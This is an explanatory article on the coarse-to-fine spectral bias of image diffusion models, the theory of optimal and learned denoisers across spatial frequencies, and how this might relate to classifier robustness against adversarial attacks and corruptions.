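# The low-frequency bias of diffusion models and its relation to classifier robustness

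## Diffusion models, spatial frequency and classifier robustness

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen work this way. The broad layout of the picture forms early in the process, and fine details such as fur, leaves and lettering form late. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". Classifiers do well on pictures that resemble their training data, but an attacker can often make them return a wrong label with pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice.

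One suspected cause of classifiers' lack of robustness is that they rely on fine detail that people ignore. Diffusion models seem to favor coarse structure, so researchers have tried to give classifiers the same preference. Some classify directly with a diffusion model, some use one to clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and others train classifiers on a diffusion model's outputs or internal features. Any resulting robustness may come from the preference for coarse structure or from some other property of diffusion models. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms from signal processing, generative modelling and security testing.

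### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness rises and falls across an image, counted here in cycles per image width. In a photograph of a tabby cat on a pale sofa, the brightness along one row of pixels is high over the sofa, drops where the cat lies and rises again on the other side, which gives a frequency of about one. If the cat fills half the width and has fifteen stripes, the stripes have a frequency of thirty. Single hairs and the weave of the fabric have even higher frequencies, because they change the brightness from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies carry the layout and large shapes of an image, while high frequencies carry its edges and texture.

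An image N pixels wide can hold frequencies up to N/2 cycles across its width, because a full cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. The limit is 112 cycles for the 224-pixel images common in work on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and 16 for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten classes. The tabby's stripes would be too fine to appear in a CIFAR-10 image. "High frequency" therefore means something different on the two sets, and a finding about a given frequency in one does not carry over to the same frequency in the other.

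The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of this kind. For a grey image of N by N pixels, with brightness x(m, n) in column m and row n, it is

X(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels, u counts cycles across the image and v counts cycles down it. Each X(u, v) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that wave and its phase gives the wave's position. The transform is invertible, so it holds the same information as the pixels in a different arrangement, a point that *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, an essay on the frequency view of diffusion models, illustrates on photographs.

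Squaring the magnitude gives the power at each frequency. Averaging the power over all directions turns the two-dimensional grid into a single curve, the power spectrum, which shows how much of the image's variance lies at each spatial frequency. The curve of a typical photograph falls steeply from low to high frequencies, roughly as a power law. Gaussian noise has a flat curve because its power is, on average, equal at all frequencies. The power spectrum leaves out the phases, so scrambling the phases of the cat photograph would leave the spectrum unchanged even though the cat would disappear.

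A low-pass filter removes all frequencies above a chosen cutoff, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter removes all frequencies below a cutoff, which leaves something like a line drawing.

### How a diffusion model works

Training begins with a forward process that spoils clean images in a controlled way. Let x_0 be the clean image and ε an image of pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation one. The noisy image at step t is

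x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε.

As t grows, a_t falls from one towards zero and s_t rises from zero towards one. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made the method competitive for images, used 1,000 steps. With its settings, a_t ends at about 0.006, so almost nothing of the photograph remains. The formula gives the noisy image at any step without computing the earlier steps.

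Dividing by a_t gives x_0 + (s_t/a_t) ε, which is the original image plus noise of standard deviation s_t/a_t. This ratio is the noise level σ. It also gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at each frequency f:

SNR(f) = P(f)/σ²,

where P(f) is the image's power, in units that give noise of standard deviation one a power of one at every frequency. At a moderate σ the cat photograph may have an SNR far above one at the frequency of the cat's outline against the sofa, and far below one at the frequency of the hairs. A viewer could tell where the cat lies but could say nothing about its coat.

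The denoiser is the network that undoes the damage. It receives the noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate D(x_t, t) of the clean image. Training draws a photograph, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error

‖D(x_t, t) − x_0‖².

Training then repeats this many times with new draws, so all noise levels come up in shuffled order from the start. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the best possible estimate under squared error as the average of all plausible clean images, given the noisy one. Where noise hides the tabby's stripes, coats with stripes in every possible position are plausible, and their average is a smooth grey coat. This is why even a perfect denoiser gives blurry estimates at high noise levels.

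Many denoisers, including that of Ho and colleagues, estimate the noise ε instead of the clean image x_0. Either estimate can be converted into the other, because subtracting s_t times the estimated noise from x_t and dividing by a_t gives an estimate of x_0. The choice still changes the weight of each noise level in the loss, since an error in ε corresponds to an error in x_0 that is σ times as large. Ho and colleagues weighted the noise errors equally at all steps. Compared with the weighting that follows from the likelihood bound they used, this gives less weight to the steps with very little noise, where only fine detail remains to be restored. A study of what a diffusion model learns first therefore has to state its weighting.

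To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it runs the denoiser to estimate the clean image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image. It repeats this until no noise is left. In Ho and colleagues' set-up, the estimate's weight in the blend rises from about 1/8,000 at the first sampling step to 1 at the last. Other samplers add less fresh noise, or none, and in theory still pass through the same distribution of images at every noise level.

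Some diffusion models, such as Imagen's base model, work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion instead adds and removes noise in a latent space, a compressed representation of the image, and a separate network decodes the result into pixels. Frequencies in the latent representation are not the same as frequencies in the image, so a claim about one needs to be checked separately before it is applied to the other.

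A trained denoiser can also supply image features for a small classifier. One adds a chosen amount of noise to an image, runs the denoiser once and records the activations of an inner layer. These activations, called diffusion features, are a list of numbers that describes the image.

### Attacks, corruptions and shape bias

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err. Its size is usually limited to "l-infinity 8/255". Each pixel of a colour image consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and this limit lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 in either direction, about 3 per cent of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such numbers. Other tests limit the l2 size, the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change.

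Neither limit restricts the frequency of the perturbation. An attacker may brighten the whole cat photograph by 8, or overlay a one-pixel checkerboard of +8 and −8. The two changes have equal power, but the first is at frequency zero and the second is at the highest frequency the image can hold. Because a photograph has so little power at high frequencies, the checkerboard is much larger than the brightening relative to the photograph's own content at the same frequency. Much of the intuition that links robustness to coarse structure comes from this difference.

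Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack on neural networks, finds such perturbations when the attacker has access to the network. The gradient of the classifier's loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the correct label less likely. PGD moves every value one small step in the harmful direction, clips whatever has left the permitted range, and repeats:

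x_(k+1) = Π[x_k + η · sign(∇L(f(x_k), y))].

Here f is the classifier, L its loss, y the true label, η the step size and Π the projection (clipping). *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) generates training attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255 under the 8/255 limit. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the other six allow the attack to change direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that repetition and random starting points make PGD much stronger than its one-step predecessor.

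Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. It is an upper estimate because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed. A classifier can also make PGD fail by accident. When the classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions.

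In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

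Most defences that run a diffusion model at test time add fresh noise to each input before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. An attack step that helps against one draw of the noise may be useless against another, and a tester can therefore mistake an unpredictable classifier for a robust one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tests randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws and follows the average. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step in their tests of such defences.

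Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the classifier on attacked images instead of clean ones. For each training image, the attack searches for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With ten PGD steps, each weight update requires ten extra gradient computations. Any method that uses diffusion models for robustness has to be compared with adversarial training or improve it.

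Common corruptions are forms of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or changed contrast, that are not designed to fool a classifier. They affect different spatial frequencies. Pixel noise swamps fine detail and blur removes it, whereas fog adds a smooth haze that disturbs mainly the low frequencies. A classifier that relies on coarse structure might be expected to cope with noise and blur, but the same reasoning does not apply to fog. A score averaged over many corruptions can hide this difference.

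Shape bias comes from research comparing machine vision with human vision. The test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. If a classifier gives the shape on 60 images out of 100, the texture on 20 and something else on the remaining 20, its shape bias is 60/80, or 75 per cent. A classifier with 6 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 92 others also scores 75 per cent, so shape bias does not measure accuracy. Shape is also distinct from low frequency, since a line drawing of a cat has a clear shape but very little low-frequency content.

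### Three meanings of "spectral bias"

"Spectral bias" is a general name for any preference for low frequencies, and the literature applies it to at least three different things.

Generation order is the order in which a diffusion model fixes frequencies as it produces an image. A low-frequency bias here would mean that a cat's position settles before its stripes do. Learning order is the order in which the model learns to reproduce parts of the data distribution during training. A low-frequency bias here would mean that a half-trained model already places cats correctly but renders their coats badly. Frequency sensitivity is how strongly the output of a classifier or feature extractor reacts to changes at each frequency. One can measure it by adding a single wave of fixed strength to an image and recording the change in the output, or by taking the Fourier transform of the perturbations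 that an adversarial attack produces.

None of these implies another. For example, a model can have a generation order without a learning order. For simple data, a formula gives the best denoiser without any training, and a sampler that uses it still fixes frequencies in some order. Two networks can also learn coarse and fine structure in opposite orders but generate images in the same way, if both end at the best denoiser.

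Frequency sensitivity is also independent of generation order and learning order. A sampler that settles coarse structure first must still add fine detail, such as hairs, at low noise levels. The denoiser has to respond to fine detail at that stage or its images would be blurred, so features taken from it then could be highly sensitive to high frequencies. Similarly, a network that learns coarse cues first can later learn fine ones and rely mostly on those by the end of training. Conversely, placing a low-pass filter in front of a classifier makes it insensitive to high frequencies regardless of the order in which it learned, and the classifier has no generation order because it generates no images.

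The term "frequency" can also cause confusion because the older theory of neural networks applies it to functions rather than images. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses "spectral bias" for the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first, and distinguishes the frequency of the function from the frequency of the image. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input moves through the space of all images. For example, a classifier that depends only on a picture's average brightness, but switches its label with every one per cent of extra brightness, is a very high-frequency function of the lowest image frequency. A classifier whose score rises in proportion to the strength of a fine checkerboard is a low-frequency function of a high image frequency. Evidence that networks learn low-frequency functions first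 therefore does not by itself show that they are biased towards low image frequencies.

### The argument and its links

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) suggested that denoising "might bias" a diffusion model used as a classifier "towards capturing low-frequency information", and so towards the overall shape of an object. Huang and colleagues started from a related hypothesis about diffusion features, that a network trained to recover images from noise should encode features that survive noise. The full argument is that diffusion models favour coarse structure, that features or images obtained from them inherit this bias, and that classifiers that rely on coarse structure resist attacks and corruptions.

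The claim that diffusion models favour coarse structure can refer to the order in which they generate an image or the order in which they learn. The least obvious step in linking this bias to robustness is that a classifier would inherit it. A good generator reproduces the power spectrum of its training photographs, so its finished images should be no coarser than the photographs, whatever order their parts appeared in. A classifier trained on those images would have no evident reason to develop a preference for low frequencies. A classifier that uses the diffusion model's internal features is more likely to inherit the bias, although this depends heavily on the noise level at which the features are read. An attacker can still use low-frequency perturbations against a classifier that ignores fine detail.

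Different kinds of study bear on different parts of the chain.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Derive the best denoiser for data with a known power spectrum | Whether diffusion models should favour coarse structure, and why | Whether real networks come close to the best denoiser |
| Measurement | Record the spectra of half-finished images, or the frequency sensitivity of features and classifiers | Whether the preference exists, and whether features or images share it | What causes it |
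| Intervention | Change the noise, the data or a filter and keep the rest fixed | Whether frequency is the cause at any point in the chain | Side effects of the change |
| Attack test | Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and with EOT where the defence is random | Whether a given classifier resists attack | Why it resists |
| Training experiment | Train matched classifiers that differ in one ingredient | Whether that ingredient adds robustness | Whether the ingredient works through frequency |

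*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) correlates low- and high-frequency bias with several kinds of generalisation, including adversarial robustness, across many existing ImageNet classifiers. These models also differ in how they were trained, so a correlation may reflect those differences. Jaini and colleagues give the same caution about their own comparison of shape bias with accuracy on blurred images.

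Attack tests and training experiments on diffusion-based classifiers evaluate the whole explanation at once, so a good score does not confirm its individual parts. Other factors could also produce that score. Generated images give a classifier more training data, and a large text-to-image model has been trained on far more images than an ordinary classifier. Denoisers also train on noisy inputs, which might make their features more stable even without generative modelling. Separating these explanations requires a control that keeps one factor and removes another. For their control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same architecture trained to classify noisy images, which keeps the exposure to noise but removes the generative task.

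## The theory of why coarse structure is generated first

The order in which an image diffusion model generates structure follows from the power spectra of photographs and Gaussian noise. The spectrum of photographs falls steeply with frequency, while the spectrum of the noise is flat. As the noise level rises, the noise therefore overwhelms fine detail long before layout. The model reverses this process, so it recovers the layout first.

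Ho and colleagues noticed in 2020 that large-scale features appear early in sampling and details late. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) gave the first explanation in terms of spectra in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, and they credit Kreis and colleagues with a concurrent observation. They mainly proposed a different generator, which learns to reverse blurring instead of added noise. Their analysis showed that ordinary diffusion also works from coarse to fine, although its design makes no explicit use of image structure. Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind developed the analysis in a 2024 essay whose title named the idea, *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, predicting each from the ones before it, as most language models do with words. In Dieleman's comparison, the elements are spatial frequencies,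 from the lowest to the highest.

### Falling power and flat noise

The power spectrum of natural images roughly follows

P(f) = K · f^(−α),

where K sets the overall contrast and α is usually close to 2. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Dieleman averaged the spectra of photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and fitted α = 2.454. He attributes the excess over 2 to the man-made objects in many of the pictures, whose smooth surfaces and straight edges add low-frequency content. With α = 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by 4, and with Dieleman's value it divides the power by about 5.5. Between 1 and 100 cycles per image, the power falls by a factor of 10,000 in one case and about 80,000 in the other.

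These figures are for the power of a single wave. An image contains many more fine waves than coarse ones, and with α = 2 their greater number offsets their lower power, so the waves between 5 and 10 cycles hold about as much total variance as those between 50 and 100. The variance of the fine detail is divided among thousands of weak waves. White noise adds the same power to every wave, so it obscures the weak ones first.

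The power of the noisy image is easy to work out. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so each coefficient of the noisy image is the image's coefficient plus a random one. Squaring the magnitude produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the image. On average, then,

E|X_σ(f)|² = |X_0(f)|² + σ².

Rissanen and colleagues prove this in an appendix. On a plot, the spectrum of the noisy image has the shape of a hinge. It follows the image's curve down from the low frequencies and flattens where it meets the noise. Raising σ lifts the flat part, and Dieleman compares this to a rising tide. The two curves cross where P(f) = σ², which gives the frequency

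f* = (K/σ²)^(1/α).

With α = 2, halving the noise level doubles f*. With α = 2.454, it raises f* by a factor of about 1.76.

In *DCTdiff*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) state the same identity as a theorem and present it as a proof that image diffusion is spectral autoregression. They add noise continuously, with strength g(s) at time s, so σ² at time t is the integral of g(s)² from 0 to t. Their proof assumes that the process adds noise without shrinking the image and that the noise is uncorrelated between pixels. It averages only over the noise, so the identity holds for every image, whatever its spectrum. The frequency order comes from the power law, which Ning and colleagues take from earlier measurements of photographs. They also derive the time at which a given frequency f reaches a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, which is proportional to f^(−α) if noise is added at a constant rate.

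The assumption that the image does not shrink matters little, because dividing the noisy image by a_t undoes the shrinking. The assumption that the noise is uncorrelated is essential, because it makes the noise spectrum flat. A more serious problem is that the theorem does not justify the word "autoregression". It covers only the forward process, in which noise destroys an image. Explaining generation also requires knowing how the denoiser behaves, and a power spectrum does not show whether a model predicts fine waves from coarse ones.

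### The highest detectable frequency

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write out the ratio P(f)/σ² for each step of the standard process. In the notation used here it is

SNR_t(f) = a_t² P(f) / s_t²,

where the step t enters only through the factor a_t²/s_t², which all frequencies share. The ratio between the SNRs of any two frequencies is therefore the same at every step, and the ranking never changes. If the wave at 1 cycle has 10,000 times the power of the wave at 100 cycles, it has 10,000 times the SNR throughout.

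To turn this into a timetable, Dieleman chooses an SNR of 1 as the threshold of detection and applies it to rectified flow, the form of diffusion behind Stable Diffusion 3. Rectified flow mixes image and noise in the proportions a_t = 1 − t and s_t = t, with t running from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise. A frequency is detectable when

P(f) > (t/(1 − t))².

If the spectrum is, for example, P(f) = 100/f², the condition becomes f < 10(1 − t)/t. Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0. At t = 0.9, only waves of up to 1.1 cycles are detectable. The limit rises to 10 cycles halfway through, at t = 0.5, and to 112 cycles, the finest horizontal or vertical wave in a 224-pixel image, at t = 0.08. Most of the frequency range therefore becomes detectable in the second half of the process.

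The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, as Dieleman acknowledges. With a threshold of 4, all the limits in this example would be half as high. The timing also depends on the schedule, since a different a_t and s_t would reach the same noise levels at different times. Neither choice changes the order from coarse to fine, because any process that gradually removes white noise passes through the same values of σ from high to low.

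Each noise level corresponds to a range of frequencies, so a training loss that gives more weight to some noise levels also gives more weight to the corresponding frequencies. Dieleman believes this largely explains the success of diffusion models on images, because developers can adjust the weights to suit the human eye, which is much more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. He does not test this in the essay.

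### The best denoiser for Gaussian data

Whether a frequency is detectable is a property of the noisy image, and this alone doesn't determine what the denoiser does with that frequency. For Gaussian data, a short calculation shows what it does.

Consider one covariance mode, a direction in image space along which the data vary independently of the others, with variance λ. Let c be the clean image's coordinate along this direction, measured from the dataset's mean, and let y = c + σe be the noisy value, where e is standard Gaussian noise. Suppose the denoiser estimates c by multiplying y by a number w. Its expected squared error is

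E(wy − c)² = (1 − w)²λ + w²σ².

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking and the second is the noise let through. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = λ/(λ + σ²).

In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, w = SNR/(1 + SNR). When the mode's variance λ is far above the noise variance σ², w is close to one and the denoiser leaves the mode's noisy value almost unchanged. When λ is far below σ², w is close to zero and the denoiser returns nearly the dataset's mean for that mode. When λ = σ², w is one half and the output is halfway between the noisy value and the mean.

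For Gaussian data, no denoiser has a lower squared error than the Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener published in 1949. *Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) proves this for images scaled by a_t and uses it to choose noise schedules. For data that are not Gaussian, the filter is still the best linear denoiser. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) show in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that this is because the squared error of a linear denoiser depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, so a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance leads to the same optimum.

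The modes are Fourier waves if the statistics of the images are the same at every position, which is roughly true of varied photographs. In that case, λ equals P(f). In a set of aligned face portraits, the modes are face-like patterns, but the ones with the highest variance are still coarse variations in shape, and the ones with the lowest are fine textures.

With λ(f) = 100/f², the halfway point λ = σ² lies at f = 10/σ. The table gives the factor w for three frequencies at three noise levels.

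| Noise level σ | Frequency where w = 0.5 | w at f = 1 (λ = 100) | w at f = 10 (λ = 1) | w at f = 50 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

At σ = 10, the denoiser returns half of the broadest wave and almost nothing else. At σ = 1, it returns nearly all of that wave and half of the wave at 10 cycles. It returns half of the wave at 50 cycles only once σ has fallen to 0.2.

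A denoiser can still detect waves that span the whole image at σ = 10. In a 224 × 224 image with this spectrum, the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, leaving aside the average brightness, so the noise is nearly forty times as strong as the picture. A single pixel is useless on its own, but an image-wide wave affects all 50,000 pixels, and the noise largely cancels when the denoiser adds up the pixel values with the right signs.

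### From single estimates to a finished image

A sampler calls the denoiser many times, and each estimate influences the next noisy image. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved the whole path exactly for Gaussian data and a sampler that adds no fresh noise. With images in the unscaled form x_0 + σε, the coordinate y along one mode changes with the noise level according to

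dy/dσ = (y − wy)/σ = σy/(λ + σ²).

The solution is a y proportional to √(λ + σ²). Multiplying by w gives the denoiser's estimate, and comparing that with the finished image gives the share of the mode's final amplitude already present in the estimate:

√(λ/(λ + σ²)).

In the example at σ = 1, the estimate contains 99.5 per cent of the final amplitude at 1 cycle, 71 per cent at 10 cycles and 20 per cent at 50 cycles. Each mode grows fastest when the noise variance is close to its own, so the modes emerge in descending order of variance.

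In this solution, when no fresh noise is added, the random starting image determines every wave of the finished one, including the fine detail. Coarse structure comes "first" only in the sense that it appears in the denoiser's estimate before the fine waves do. Someone watching the noisy image itself may not notice this order. Wang and Vastola describe the impression of a complete picture emerging from behind the noise, whereas the sequence of estimates begins with an outline.

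Coarse structure is also settled earlier in a stronger sense, because fresh noise added late in sampling barely changes it. Suppose the sampler, at noise level σ, adds fresh noise as strong as the noise already present. By the same solution, this shifts the mode in the finished image by σ/√(λ + σ²), in units of the mode's typical size. At σ = 1 in the example, the shift is 0.10 at 1 cycle, 0.71 at 10 cycles and 0.98 at 50 cycles, so the added noise hardly changes the layout but almost completely changes the finest texture. At σ = 10, the shift at 1 cycle is 0.71, so noise added early can still change the layout.

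### Photographs are not Gaussian

Gaussian images with the same power spectrum as photographs look like clouds. They have no edges, because an edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up, and the waves are independent in a Gaussian image whose statistics are the same everywhere. Photographs do have edges, so the Gaussian calculation may not apply to a denoiser trained on them.

Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, compared the formula with three networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces. They compared scores, where the score is the denoiser's estimate minus the noisy image, divided by σ². At noise levels above 1.08, the Gaussian formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the networks' score. Part of that agreement is automatic, because at high noise the noisy image dominates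 the score and even a poor estimate of the clean image changes it little. However, a baseline that used only the dataset's mean did worse than the full Gaussian, so the covariance also contributes.

Comparing whole sampling paths is a harder test, since small errors could build up. From the same starting noise, the Gaussian solution stayed close to the CIFAR-10 network's path for about 9 steps, down to σ ≈ 1.92, and to the two face networks' paths for about 17 steps, down to σ ≈ 4.37. The finished Gaussian images had colors, backgrounds and object placement in common with the networks' images. Wang and Vastola also replaced the first 15 to 30 per cent of the sampling steps with the Gaussian solution and still obtained high-quality images.

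The agreement breaks down at low noise, which limits the theory because fine detail appears there. A trained network can use relations between waves that a linear formula ignores. Once the coarse waves have revealed the outline of a cat against a sofa, a network trained on many photographs can predict a sharp edge there and fill in some of the fine waves that make it up before those waves are detectable on their own. The factor λ/(λ + σ²) treats each wave separately, so it may predict that some fine detail appears later than it does.

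### An average and gradual order

The link between noise level and frequency is an average over many photographs, and a single picture can depart from it considerably. Suppose a 224-pixel photograph shows wallpaper with thirty faint vertical stripes, whose brightness varies by 0.1 either way. The stripes concentrate their variance in one wave, whose power is about 125 in the units of the example. At σ = 1 the noise has a power of 1, so the stripes stand out clearly in the spectrum of the noisy image. In the average photograph, a wave at 30 cycles has a power of only 0.11. The linear denoiser relies on this average, so it keeps only a tenth of the stripes' contrast. A trained network can learn to recognize stripes and keep more of their contrast. If it does, it settles a fairly high frequency early when generating this image.

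The transition from coarse to fine is also gradual. With α = 2, the factor w falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a ninefold range of frequencies. At σ = 1 in the example, this range runs from 3.3 to 30 cycles, and all the waves in it are partly settled at once. With Dieleman's steeper spectrum, the range is still about sixfold. A language model, in contrast, fixes each word before starting the next, so Dieleman calls diffusion a soft or approximate version of autoregression.

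### Dependence on the data and the noise

In this derivation, the order in which modes settle depends only on the dataset's covariance and the noise, not on any property of a neural network. If all modes had the same variance, a sampler using the Gaussian formula would settle them all at the same time. Changing the noise can have the same effect. Falck and colleagues trained models with noise shaped like the image spectrum, so that no frequency settles before the others.

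Dieleman averaged the spectra of speech and music recordings and found that power peaks at around 300 to 400 hertz and falls off on both sides. White noise still hides the weakest frequencies first, but here these include some of the lowest as well as the highest. A diffusion model of the raw waveform should therefore begin near the peak and work outwards in both directions. Falck and colleagues nevertheless list audio among the kinds of data with a power-law spectrum, and illustrate this with recordings from the same GTZAN collection. The peak is near the bottom of the audible range, which extends to about 20,000 hertz, so power does fall with frequency over most of that range. A strict order from low to high would require it to fall over the whole range.

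Many audio models instead work on spectrograms, which show how the strength of each pitch changes over time. Dieleman treated spectrograms of the same kind of clips as images and found that their spatial spectrum does follow a power law. The sound is the same in both cases, so the choice of representation alone can create or remove a low-to-high order. This is one reason to check whether results for pixels also hold in Stable Diffusion's latent space.

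The formula does not determine which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to. A near-optimal denoiser suppresses nearly all but the lowest frequencies at σ = 10 and keeps almost all frequencies at very low noise, so a classifier could not inherit one fixed frequency bias from it.

The formula also does not cover learning order, because it describes a denoiser that has already reached its optimum. Wang and Pehlevan treat learning order as a separate problem, and their law for the speed of learning requires further assumptions about the network and how training changes its weights.

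## What diffusion models learn first in training

A network approaches the best denoiser gradually, over thousands of training steps, and it may learn some frequencies long before others. Earlier research on ordinary neural networks gave a reason to expect low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a curve that combined ten waves of different frequencies. The networks fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated that the time a simple two-layer network needs to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k². Classifiers show a similar pattern. In an experiment in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized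 Linear Models* (2021), the boundary that a network drew between two classes was smooth at first and gained finer wiggles later in training.

These results concern the frequency of the function a network computes, which differs from spatial frequency in an image. In the Deep Image Prior experiment, published in 2018, Ulyanov and colleagues trained a convolutional network to turn one fixed array of random numbers into one noisy photograph. When they stopped training early, the output was cleaner than the photograph the network was trained to copy. Wang and Pehlevan cite later work by Chakrabarty and Maji that traced this to the network fitting the low spatial frequencies of its target first, which contain most of the photograph but little of the noise. When the noise also had strong low frequencies, the method failed to remove them.

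Neither finding establishes what a diffusion model learns first. The Deep Image Prior network learns to reproduce one image from one input, whereas a denoiser receives a new image and new noise at every training step and has to learn a rule that works for all of them. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn low frequencies first regardless of amplitude, but in photographs the low frequencies also have the highest variance. If a diffusion model learns coarse structure first, the cause could be either its low frequency or its high variance.

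### A linear denoiser

Wang and Pehlevan worked out the learning order exactly for a linear denoiser, which multiplies the noisy image by a matrix and adds a constant, with a separate matrix for each noise level. They assumed that training averages over all images and all noise and moves in infinitely small steps (gradient flow). As with the Wiener filter, the result depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so it also applies to photographs.

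Their result is easiest to follow for one covariance mode of variance λ, with data centred on zero. The denoiser multiplies the mode's noisy value by w, as in the derivation of the Wiener filter, and the slope of its expected squared error with respect to w is 2[(λ + σ²)w − λ]. Gradient flow moves w against the slope, at a speed set by the learning rate η:

dw/dτ = −2η(λ + σ²)(w − w*), with w* = λ/(λ + σ²).

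Here τ is training time and w* is the best value, the Wiener factor. The solution is

w(τ) = w* + (w(0) − w*) · exp(−2η(σ² + λ)τ),

so the distance to the best value shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to σ² + λ. The table gives this sum for a spectrum of λ = 100/f², the same example as before.

| Noise level σ | f = 1 (λ = 100) | f = 10 (λ = 1) | f = 50 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 101 | 100 |
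| 1 | 101 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

The denoiser learns the lowest-frequency wave about 1,250 times as fast as the highest-frequency one at noise level σ = 0.2, but only twice as fast at σ = 10. The tendency to learn low frequencies first therefore comes almost entirely from the low noise levels.

A generated image depends on the denoiser at every noise level, because the sampler passes through all of them. While w is zero, the sampler shrinks the mode in proportion to the noise and leaves it with almost no variance. To give the mode its proper variance, the sampler has to stop shrinking it once the noise falls below √λ, which requires w to be near one at all lower noise levels. At those levels σ² is smaller than λ, so the rate at which the mode is learned lies between λ and 2λ, and the training time needed is proportional to 1/λ. For weights that start at zero, the generated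 variance is halfway to its target on a logarithmic scale at roughly τ = ln 2/(2ηλ). Wang and Pehlevan integrated the sampler's equation exactly and obtained the same law, τ ∝ λ^(−α) with α close to 1.

A mode with one tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. In the example spectrum, a wave at 10 cycles has a variance of 1 and a wave at about 32 cycles has a variance of 0.1. If the model needs 1,000 training steps to generate the first wave with the right strength, it needs about 10,000 for the second. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why details in generated images, such as finger joints and the strokes of letters, are so often wrong.

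For this spectrum the learning time grows as f², which resembles the result of Basri and colleagues but has a different cause. The linear denoiser learns high-frequency waves slowly only because they have low variance. If a dataset had equal variance at all frequencies, the model would learn them all at the same rate, and if fine texture had the highest variance, the model would learn texture first. By contrast, Rahaman and colleagues' networks learned low-frequency waves first even when the high-frequency ones were stronger.

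### Depth, weight sharing and local filters

Real denoisers have many layers. Wang and Pehlevan solved a two-layer version in which the second matrix is the transpose of the first. This model's weight for each mode rises along an S-shaped curve, and while the weight is small, it doubles about every ln 2/(8ηλ). This doubling time does not depend on the noise level, so the model learns fine modes slowly even at high noise, where the single-layer denoiser learned all modes at similar speeds. The generated variance again follows a law close to 1/λ.

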